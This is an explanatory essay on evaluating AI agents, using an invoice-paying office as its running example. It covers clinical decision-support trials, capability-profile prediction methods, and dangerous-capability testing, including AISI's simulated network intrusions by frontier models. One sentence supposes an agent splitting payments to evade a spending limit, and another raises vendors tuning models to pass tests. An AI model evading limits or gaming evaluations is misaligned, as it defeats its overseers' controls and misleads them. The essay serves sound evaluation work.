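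The benefit of review depends heavily on d, which offices rarely measure. If the clerk caught only 30% of wrong payments, an agent with a 2% error rate would cost $7.20 with review, more than the clerks alone. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a field study in two Nigerian clinics, suggests this is a real danger. Health workers drafted a care plan, read a language model's comments on it, and revised it if they agreed. They followed about a third of the recommendations, but were only slightly more likely than chance to pick the ones that brought their plans closer to a doctor's. The office can measure its own d by adding payments it knows are wrong to the clerk's queue, as long as none of them can go out.

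Restricting the task works if the failures are concentrated in a group that the agent can recognise, such as handwritten invoices.

More testing is worth paying for if it could change the decision. Another 300 invoices from different suppliers might cost $5 each to prepare and grade, or $1,500 in total. Reviewing 2,000 invoices costs $4,000 a month, so the extra test would pay for itself in under two weeks if it allowed the office to drop review. The manager should decide the number of extra invoices beforehand, because if she keeps adding a few until the result looks good, a bad agent could eventually pass by luck.

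### A trial beside the clerks

The easiest way to get more evidence may be to let the agent process live invoices without paying any. The clerks work as usual, and the agent records what it would have done. Someone then investigates every disagreement and a sample of the agreements, since the clerk and the agent can both be wrong. A month of this covers 2,000 current invoices. If the agent makes no mistakes on the 1,500 ordinary ones, the upper bound on its error rate for that group falls from 2.1% to about 0.2%, before any correction for clustering.

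Before the trial begins, the manager should write down what she expects, because it is easy to look at a bad result afterwards and decide that it was roughly what everyone expected. From the earlier test, she might predict 15 wrong payments in the month and no more than 200 needless referrals. If the true average is 15 wrong payments, nearly all months will have between 8 and 23. A month with 40 would mean that the test invoices were easier than the real ones or that the work has changed, and she should find out which before going further.

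A silent trial can't show how people will react to the agent, so the next step is a staged release. The office could let the agent pay a tenth of its suppliers, chosen at random, and compare the results with those for the rest. Starting with the easiest suppliers would limit possible losses but provide little evidence of how the agent would handle the others. The manager should also name someone who can stop the agent, and set the conditions under which that person would do so.

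Once the agent is paying every supplier, a clerk should keep checking a random sample, say 100 released payments a month. Complaints aren't enough, because suppliers who get paid twice may keep quiet. If the true rate of wrong payments is 1%, four or more will turn up by chance in only about one month in 50, so finding that many would be a reasonable signal to stop and investigate.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

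Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, followed most of these steps with a tool called AI Consult. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship instead of a medical degree, see most of its patients. As they type their notes, the tool's language model checks for mistakes and shows green for no concern, yellow for advice they may open, or red for a serious problem they must acknowledge. The officers make all the decisions.

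*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's staff audited 100 random cases from an early version of the tool in 2024 and found no unsafe advice. The audit was a reasonable basis for more testing but for little else, because by the 3/n rule up to 3% of the advice could still have been unsafe, which would mean 12,000 of Penda's 400,000 visits a year.

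Penda then rebuilt the tool and gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics from January to April 2025. For the other half, the tool recorded the alerts it would have given but didn't show them. The study reports 39,849 visits, but its totals for the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, from March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

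The live release uncovered problems that testing had missed. With many clinicians using the tool at once, its answers came too late to be useful, and Penda had to rewrite part of the software. Clinicians also ignored many of the red alerts. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so the tool was making little difference. After Penda began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with colleagues, the share fell to 20% among those who could see the alerts but stayed at 40% in the shadow group. Without that group, Penda couldn't have told how much of the improvement came from the tool and the coaching.

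The benefit to patients was less clear. After eight days, 3.8% of patients in the AI group who answered a follow-up call said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. About 60% of patients gave no answer. Visits also took longer in the AI group, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. The doctors' ratings agreed only modestly (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). OpenAI, which makes the underlying model (GPT-4o), paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

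### The later trial

A second study of AI Consult had different funding and used patient outcomes as its main measure. The Gates Foundation paid for it and PATH, a global health non-profit, sponsored it, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Some of the researchers, including Korom, had also worked on the first study.

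The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and dying. A panel of Kenyan family doctors judged each case without knowing the patient's group. The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Because each clinician would see about 90 patients, they allowed for clustering by assuming a design effect of 1.5. By the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.006, so even slight clustering matters when clusters are large.

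Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. A reader could easily miss from this that the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

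The result makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a small benefit or a slight harm. Bilal Mateen of PATH, one of the researchers, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The finance manager has an easier problem, since she can count wrong payments directly and sees 2,000 invoices a month.

The panel also reviewed notes from 2,000 visits and rated diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate more often in the AI group. Abaluck and colleagues found a similar split in Nigeria, where academic doctors who read the notes preferred the AI-assisted plans, but doctors who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement. An office could be misled in the same way if it graded its agent on how well it explained its payments rather than on the payments themselves.

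An expert panel in the Kenyan trial reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with a red alert and judged 42 (4.2%) at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The early audit had found none in 100. The figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from different versions of the tool and the later sample contained only red alerts, but they show that finding no unsafe advice in a sample of 100 rules out little. Reviewers found no serious harm caused by the tool, though Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. An independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial.

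### Testing again after a change

Both Kenyan studies used GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. AI Consult can run on almost any model, so Penda could replace GPT-4o without much work. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to do better, but describe their results as specific to the version they tested. A new model may make different mistakes, even if it fixes some of GPT-4o's.

The same is true of the invoice agent when the vendor changes the model or harness, so the office's contract should require notice of any change. The evaluator can then run the old and new versions on the same invoices and compare the results case by case. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) makes this kind of comparison using the number of successes per task over repeated runs, which also reveals tasks that have become less reliable but still sometimes succeed.

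Suppose the old version makes 12 errors on 400 invoices and the new one makes 10. The new version may have fixed nine of the old errors and made seven new ones, and that difference is too small to be real evidence that it is better. Someone should look at the seven new errors. If they all involve changed bank details, the office should keep the old version. The evaluator should also include some invoices that neither version has seen, in case the vendor tuned the new one on the old test.

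The workload can change while the software stays the same. If the office takes over a firm whose suppliers send mostly scanned invoices in unfamiliar layouts, the old test no longer represents the office's work. If the invoices fall into the same groups and only the group sizes have changed, the evaluator can estimate the effect by reweighting the old results. New kinds of invoice need new test cases, and a clerk should handle these invoices until the results are in.

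## Predicting performance on tasks that were not tested

Suppose the agent has paid suppliers reliably for six months, and the finance manager now wants it to check staff expense claims and work out why some suppliers' accounts don't balance. She has tested it only on invoices. A new trial for each job would take weeks, and more jobs will keep coming up. The vendor's overall score is available immediately, but it is the same for every job.

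Between judging a system by named tasks and judging it by an overall score, some researchers take a middle position. They measure the system's abilities once, describe each task by the abilities it demands, and predict success by comparing the two. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with the high jump. Knowing that an athlete cleared 85% of her attempts is of little use without knowing how high the bars were, but if we know her limit is two metres, we can predict that she will almost certainly fail at three.

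Epoch's index also compares ability with difficulty, but Epoch estimates difficulty from models' scores, so the index can't rate a task that no model has tried. To predict performance on such a task, an evaluator has to judge its difficulty from the task itself.

### From rubrics to an ability profile

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues predict performance on untested tasks with a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which they describe in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 rubrics, each for one kind of demand. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and working out what other people believe. Five cover areas of knowledge, from natural science to everyday life. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Length has its own rubric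 because ten easy sums give more chances for a mistake than one, even though the arithmetic is no harder.

Each rubric runs from 0 (the task doesn't need the ability) to 5+ and gives three example questions at each level. In one puzzle, Sally will look for her marble where she left it because she didn't see Anne move it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this puzzle may be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

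The language model GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, producing almost 290,000 ratings. To check these ratings, five people rated a sample of the items and resolved their disagreements. Across the 18 rubrics, agreement between their consensus and GPT-4o averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The ratings already help explain what a benchmark measures. One set of civil service exam questions is supposed to test logical reasoning, but it also makes considerable demands on most of the other abilities, so a model could do badly on it even if its logical reasoning is sound.

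Zhou and colleagues then run a system on all the items. For each dimension, they plot the system's success rate at each demand level and fit an S-shaped curve. An item may be hard in several ways at once, so at each level they use only items whose other demands are no higher than that level. For Llama-3.1-405B and knowledge of natural science, that leaves about 3,800 items. The curve falls to 50% at level 4.3, which they take as the model's ability in that dimension. Repeating the procedure for every dimension gives a capability profile of 18 numbers.

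An ability depends much less on the mix of questions than an average score does. Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of those 3,800 items right. Adding 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest items would lower its average to below 40%, but would not change its success rate at each level or its ability of 4.3.

To predict the result on a new item, an evaluator can compare the system's profile with the item's demands. A system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail on an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the item requires level 4 in the second ability and the system has only level 2. For actual use, Zhou and colleagues recommend a more powerful predictor, a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. They trained a separate forest for each model. Each forest takes an item's 18 demand levels and a number for how hard the answer is to guess, and returns the model's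 probability of success.

### How well the predictions held up

The March 2025 preprint tested the predictions on 15 language models, and *Nature* published the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. The preprint compares the method with two predictors that work directly from a question's text: a random forest that uses word embeddings (lists of numbers representing the meanings of words) and a Llama model with eight billion parameters, fine-tuned (trained further) for this job.

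Zhou and colleagues report AUROC and calibration error. AUROC is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability of success to an item the model got right than to one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates. If a predictor gives each item in a batch an 80% chance of success and the model gets 76% of them right, the gap is four percentage points.

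| Items to predict | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84, off by 1.1 points | 0.81, off by 3.2 | 0.84, off by 4.3 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81, off by 2.2 points | 0.74, off by 4.7 | 0.79, off by 7.5 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75, off by 3.7 points | 0.48, off by 11.4 | 0.69, off by 12.1 |

These are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned Llama ranked items as well as the demand levels did, but training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model. Training with the demand levels took four seconds on a laptop chip once the items had ratings. The demand levels were clearly better on unfamiliar material, which is where an office would want a prediction. The word embeddings did slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks,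 probably because they captured patterns specific to the old ones.

The advantage was smaller for the strongest model. On entirely new benchmarks, the AUROC for OpenAI o1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71, almost the same as the fine-tuned Llama's 0.70, though predictions from the demand levels were still much better calibrated. For GPT-4o, it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute the result for o1 to a shortage of very hard items, which is plausible because o1 answered 84% of the items correctly and so left few failures to learn from. Today's leading models are stronger than o1, so evaluators will need harder items to profile them well.

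High accuracy also doesn't prove that the 18 abilities are separate. Zhou and colleagues got similar results with only six of them. This hardly matters for prediction, but it does matter to someone who wants to attribute a failure to one ability.

### Asking employees what their work needs

The most direct way to extend the method to expense claims would be to rate real claims with the same rubrics. Prunty and colleagues consider this impractical for most workplaces, because employees would have to rate many cases and few organisations have a suitable collection for a language model to rate. They therefore measure the systems in much the same way as ADeLe but ask employees which capabilities matter for their work.

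Prunty and colleagues chose 18 capabilities of their own, covering memory, control of one's own thinking, understanding of objects and space, and dealing with people. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rated almost 20,000 benchmark items from 0 to 5 on each capability. The two models' ratings barely agreed for attention or for prospective memory (remembering to do something later), so the researchers dropped both. Many of the other 16 capabilities tended to occur in the same items, which makes it hard to tell which of them caused a failure. The researchers merged these into eight broader ones.

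To estimate a system's abilities, they assume that its success on an item depends on a margin for each capability that the item needs:

margin = ability − demand

Prunty and colleagues combine the margins into one number and convert it into a probability with an S-shaped curve. Their combining rule falls between taking the average, which would let a strength make up for a weakness, and taking the smallest margin, which would make the result depend only on the weakest capability.

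The other half of the method used a questionnaire for employees, and 410 of the 539 responses were kept after quality checks. The employees came from six occupational domains, from warehouse work to programming. Each employee picked the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18, such as checking, researching and decision making. For each activity, the employee imagined building a robot helper and divided 100 points among the five capabilities it would need most.

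The suitability of a system for an activity is then

S = (w₁θ₁ᵖ + w₂θ₂ᵖ + … + wₙθₙᵖ)^(1/p)

Here θ is the system's level on each capability and w is that capability's share of the points. The exponent p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With p = 1 the formula is an ordinary weighted average, and with a large negative p the weakest capability that has any weight decides the result. Prunty and colleagues use the geometric mean, which is the limit as p approaches 0. If c is the logarithm of θ, this gives

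log S = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

### Two tasks with the same suitability score

Suppose the head clerk divides the 100 points the same way for two tasks, matching an invoice to its order and reconciling a supplier's account after a year of part payments and credit notes. For simplicity, the example uses three capabilities, with abilities and demands on the same logarithmic scale.

| | Reading | Arithmetic | Picking out relevant information |
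|---|---|---|---|
| Importance for both tasks | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Agent's ability | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Demand of matching an invoice | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Demand of reconciling an account | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The suitability score for both tasks is 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5, so the manager can't use it to choose between them. The agent exceeds the three demands of matching by 2, 3 and 1 levels. For reconciling, it exceeds two demands by one level each but falls two levels short on the capability that matters most. The manager should try it on matching only.

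Prunty and colleagues stress that an importance weight measures how much a capability matters compared with the others, not whether a system has enough of it. Their scores rank systems for a task but don't give the probability that any of them will succeed. They recommend using the scores to choose which systems to pilot, much as an employer might shortlist applicants with an aptitude test and still keep a probation period.

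With demand levels, the manager could estimate a probability, though the estimate depends on how the margins combine. The simplest version of the curve gives 50% when the combined margin is zero.

| Rule for combining margins | Matching | Reconciling |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 88% | 50% |
| Prunty and colleagues' rule | 84% | 27% |
| Weakest capability decides | 73% | 12% |

All three rules predict better performance on matching than on reconciling, but their predictions for reconciling differ widely. Even the 88% for matching is below the 95% the office requires. In ADeLe, a system's ability is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, so an ability slightly above a task's demand is far too low for releasing payments without review.

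### Six systems and one winner

Nobody knows the true abilities of a real AI system, so Prunty and colleagues first tried their method on 20 synthetic agents. They gave each agent known abilities, simulated its answers to the benchmark items, and estimated its abilities from those answers. The correlation between true and estimated values averaged 0.84 across the eight capabilities, and the lowest was 0.76.

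When the researchers let each agent in the simulation have its own baseline chance of success, they could recover the shape of its profile but hardly anything about its overall level (a correlation of 0.12). Using one baseline for all the agents raised that correlation to 0.98. It also raised the share of agent pairs that the suitability scores put in the right order from 53%, close to guessing, to 90%.

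They generated and analysed the answers with the same equations, as they acknowledge. The simulation therefore shows that the method works if those equations describe AI systems correctly, but it is not yet known whether they do.

The real systems were three Gemini models from Google and three of OpenAI's smaller models. All six had similar profiles. They were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning, reasoning about actions and tracking objects that are out of sight. The best systems outperformed the others mainly in planning and in combining and controlling information.

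Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most suitable system for all 18 activities, and Gemini 3 Flash came second. A single overall score would have led to the same choice, even though the method is meant to improve on such scores. This is partly because employees gave the most weight to planning, memory and language for nearly every activity, so the formula applied similar weights each time. Most office work may need the same capabilities, but a questionnaire limited to five capabilities per activity may also be too coarse to pick up differences. Prunty and colleagues also suspect that people overlook abilities they use without thinking, such as spatial reasoning.

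The method may be more useful for deciding where to try AI than for choosing which system to buy. Prunty and colleagues multiplied each activity's suitability by its importance to employees, and researching, administration and data analysis scored highest. On a separate map for one company that contributed 35 questionnaires, communicating and researching were the most promising activities. Problem solving was also important there, but the six systems were on average less suited to it.

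### The OECD's capability scales

The OECD uses the same idea for whole occupations. After its expert exercises of 2022, it developed nine indicators, including language, social interaction, problem solving and creativity. Its *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that the indicators describe capabilities because a list of tasks is a poor way to show a government how AI is progressing. A modern economy has thousands or tens of thousands of distinct work tasks, and most of them need several abilities at once.

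Each indicator has five levels, from problems that AI has already solved to performance that matches every aspect of the human ability. The rating is the highest level that AI reaches reliably. Where there are no good tests, as for creativity, experts use their own judgement.

The OECD finalized its first ratings in November 2024, so they predate many of the systems a buyer would consider today. In *From PISA to AI*, it announced an update for early 2026. The ratings also describe the best that AI of any kind can do, so a particular product may lack some of the abilities.

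The AI Capability Gap index (OECD, 2026) uses these indicators to measure occupations' exposure to AI. It compares what AI can do with what an occupation requires, so a small gap means that current AI is close to meeting the occupation's requirements. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports that the index covers roughly 900 occupations. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that the gap is smallest for office and administrative support and largest for occupations that depend on contextual judgement, understanding people, complex decisions and responsibility.

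Wealth Professional concludes that the gap for office workers has effectively closed and that they face an immediate risk of displacement. The OECD notes more cautiously that the effects will depend on adoption, regulation, how organisations change and what societies choose. The index gives the finance manager a reason to consider an agent for her office, but it can't help her divide up the work, because it gives a single rating to the whole occupation, which includes both matching invoices and reconciling accounts.

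### Can a language model judge difficulty?

Developers of these methods use a language model to decide how hard a task is for language models, and critics can object to this. Prunty and colleagues reply that the model only applies rubrics written by human experts, and that its own abilities aren't being tested when it does so. They also averaged the ratings of two models from different companies, because models differ in how they rate tasks. GPT-4o, for example, tended to give higher ratings for cognitive flexibility, and Gemini 3 Flash for factual knowledge.

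Gemini 3 Flash both rated the items and was one of the six systems profiled. GPT-4o also had both roles in Zhou and colleagues' study, where it was the most predictable of the 15 models. However, it was still the most predictable when the predictions came from word embeddings or the fine-tuned Llama, which didn't use its ratings, so rating the items probably gave it no special advantage.

Shared mistakes are a bigger worry. If both models rate a task as easy because its written description looks easy, their agreement doesn't make the rating right. They also agreed unevenly, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.81 for the 16 capabilities that Prunty and colleagues kept. The best defence of the ratings is that they predicted results on benchmarks left out of training, and they can be useful for that without being true in any deeper sense.

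### Whether AI systems have stable abilities

The high-jump comparison assumes that an AI system has a stable limit, like an athlete's two metres, that doesn't change with the day or the kind of bar. Zhou and colleagues have some evidence for this. A smaller selection of their items gave nearly the same profiles for all 15 models, and abilities measured on some benchmarks carried over to others, although less well for the reasoning models.

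But both studies measured the abilities of models without a harness. Prunty and colleagues point out that software that keeps track of things in the background could in effect supply the missing sense that objects still exist when out of sight. Neither study's test items include much of the long, interactive work that agents do.

AI systems may also do a task differently from people. Human programmers rely on planning and practised skills, while Prunty and colleagues suggest that AI systems often succeed at coding by matching patterns. If so, employees may describe abilities that their work requires of them but that the system doesn't use. Prunty and colleagues say only a comparison with results from real deployments can settle where relying on these descriptions goes wrong.

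A profile of abilities also leaves out how a system tends to behave. An agent may be able to respect the $1,000 limit but still split a payment to get around it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) attempts to measure such propensities as well.

### No check against deployment

Neither study compared its predictions with what happened in a workplace. Zhou and colleagues predicted answers to benchmark questions, and nobody has yet tested Prunty and colleagues' suitability scores against completed work. ADeLe's predicted success rates on new benchmarks were also off by 3.7 percentage points on average, which is a large error for the accounts office, where the manager has to know whether wrong payments stay below 1%.

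She could run a small check of the method using the agent's results on 400 invoices, which she already has. Someone who hasn't seen those results would rate a few invoices from each group with the rubrics and predict which groups the agent did worst on. Those were repeats of paid invoices and handwritten ones. The ADeLe rubrics cover only text, so someone would have to type out a handwritten invoice before rating it, and it would then get the same levels as a typed one. The prediction would probably miss the weakness on handwriting, and the office would need to add a rubric for legibility before using the method on expense claims, which often come with crumpled receipts. If the predicted order was right for the other groups, she could use the ratings to decide which kinds of claim to test first.

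## Naming harmful tasks for safety judgements

To judge whether a system is dangerous, an evaluator often has to name a task that nobody should do, unlike the deployment tasks discussed so far, and find out whether the system makes it easier. Breaking into a company's network is one example. "Could this model help a criminal?" is as vague as "Is it good at accounting?", so the evaluator has to replace it with a question that can be tested.

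### From a fear to a task

The evaluator first specifies who would do the harm, because a beginner and an experienced criminal need different kinds of help. The evaluator then describes the person's resources, including money, time, equipment and access, and lists the steps the person would have to complete. Listing the steps matters because a system that helps with nine of ten steps may still leave someone stuck on the tenth. Finally, the evaluator considers what the same person could do without the system.

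Suppose the finance manager worries that people will use chatbots to forge invoices. She might picture someone who has never worked in accounts, with a laptop and a month to spend but no access to the office's software. That person has to find out who supplies the office, produce a convincing invoice, get it paid and collect the money before anyone notices. She would compare how well that person does using a chatbot with how well someone does using only a search engine.

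Let p₀ be the chance that an attempt succeeds without the chatbot and p₁ the chance with it. If n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of attempts and L is the average loss, then

extra harm = (n₁p₁ − n₀p₀) × L

If ten people a year attempt forgery, each with a 10% chance of getting $900, the expected loss is $900 a year. If the chatbot doubles their chance of success, it doubles the loss. But if it leaves the chance at 10% and makes forgery so easy that 50 people try, the loss is five times as high. A trial that gives a fixed number of people one tool or the other can measure the change in the chance of success (p) but not in the number of people who try (n).

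### How OpenAI words its thresholds

Some AI developers publish frameworks that tie stricter safeguards to capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve AI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

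OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists two tasks, either of which would put a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, above High. The first is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The second is to start from a broad goal, then plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target.

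Both conditions make clear that the model acts alone and what it has to do. Neither specifies the tools or the budget, and neither compares the model with what attackers can already do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to show how its practices fit new laws, does include a comparison, describing cyber risk partly as lowering the barriers for malicious actors or increasing the damage they can do. The two wordings can lead to different judgements of the same model. A model that can't attack anything alone but is excellent at teaching beginners would fall short of Critical, although it lowers the barriers considerably.

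People can also disagree about what words such as "many" and "hardened" mean, so the evidence behind a rating matters. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for its model Astra. It tightened security and paused work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new controls. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level.

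Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra may have seen the answers in training, a problem called contamination, so it made a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Both tests used known flaws, but the threshold concerns unknown ones. Experts provided more relevant evidence by trying Astra on a hardened browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks.

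OpenAI later released a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers and rated it Critical too. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that its researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classified as high severity. Flaws found in real software and rated by another organisation are harder to dismiss than a benchmark score.

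*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework, so the thresholds may change. OpenAI also decides for itself whether its models have crossed them, which is one reason people ask for outside audits.

### Novices in a laboratory

In biology, the leading models of 2025 did better than experts on tests of knowledge, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. These models might help someone make a dangerous virus if beginners could turn the models' answers into laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience.

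The participants, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a real laboratory. They worked on five tasks that together model how someone makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without language models, and the other 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters off. Staff gave neither group technical guidance, and the assessors didn't know whose samples they were testing.

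Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need about 320 people per group, roughly four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

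When hardly anyone finishes, counting how far people get is more informative. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models completed 21 of them. On the task of growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Models are therefore more likely than not to help, but the trial doesn't establish that they do.

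Experts write the questions in most biology benchmarks, but a novice may not know what to ask and may miss a wrong answer. The models often gave participants incorrect information for the DNA assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. Similarly, the models in the medical trial did well alone, but their users did much worse.

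The task was easier than a real attempt because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, but harder because they couldn't study outside the sessions or ask another person for help. The study used models available from June to August 2025, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before it ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The result gives good reason to doubt that a knowledge test can show what a novice will achieve, but it is weak evidence that the models of late 2026 are safe.

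### A simulated company network

In cybersecurity, a model can attempt the whole harmful task by itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking complete control. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours.

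In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten runs. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

Ten runs give only a rough estimate. The 95% interval is 11% to 60% for three successes and 31% to 83% for six, so the newer version may not be better at this attack. The exact rate matters less here than for the invoice agent, which pays each invoice once, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

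That calculation assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker, which was true in the simulation. The network had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. They also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. In a defended company, an alarm during the first attempt might prevent the other four. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but couldn't say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

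AISI then built harder simulations. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results on the hardest so far.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Route to control of the network | Planted by AISI | None planted |
| Security controls | Weak | Strong, including automated protection on each computer |
| People responding to alerts | None | None |
| Best result | 6 of 10 runs | 12 of 12 runs |

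GPT-6.2 Astra achieved the 12 successes reported in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra solved every run it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved none. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the simulation.

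Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-defended company. Help Net Security lists AISI's caveats, which include a disabled Windows protection and a configuration mistake that gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and had no real users or cloud services.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, who warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team. But he also pointed out that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. His caveats are therefore little reassurance for a company that has weaker controls than Zero Energy and nobody watching its alerts.

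AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and thinks that better tools, a bigger budget or a person guiding the model could improve them. However, AISI ran the models without their usual safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a customer could get them to do.

### Why success counts for more than failure

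In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a second AISI simulation that focuses on industrial technology. AISI said this didn't show the model was bad at attacking industrial technology, because it had got stuck on the ordinary IT part of the network. In May, the newer version finished three of ten runs, so a safety judgement based on the April result would have needed revising within weeks.

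Two probabilities determine how much a result should change someone's mind. Let s be the chance that a dangerous model succeeds at the named task, and f the chance that a non-dangerous model also succeeds, perhaps because the task is easier than the real harm. Success multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by s/f, and failure multiplies them by (1 − s)/(1 − f).

A lot depends on elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools or a larger budget to get a model to perform as well as it can. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 20% probability that the model is dangerous, and f is 2%. A dangerous model shows its ability half the time with weak elicitation (s = 50%) and 95% of the time with strong elicitation.

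| Test | Probability of danger after success | Probability of danger after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | 86% | 11% |
| Strong elicitation | 92% | 1% |
| Strong elicitation, but half of the dangerous models would do harm by another route | 86% | 12% |

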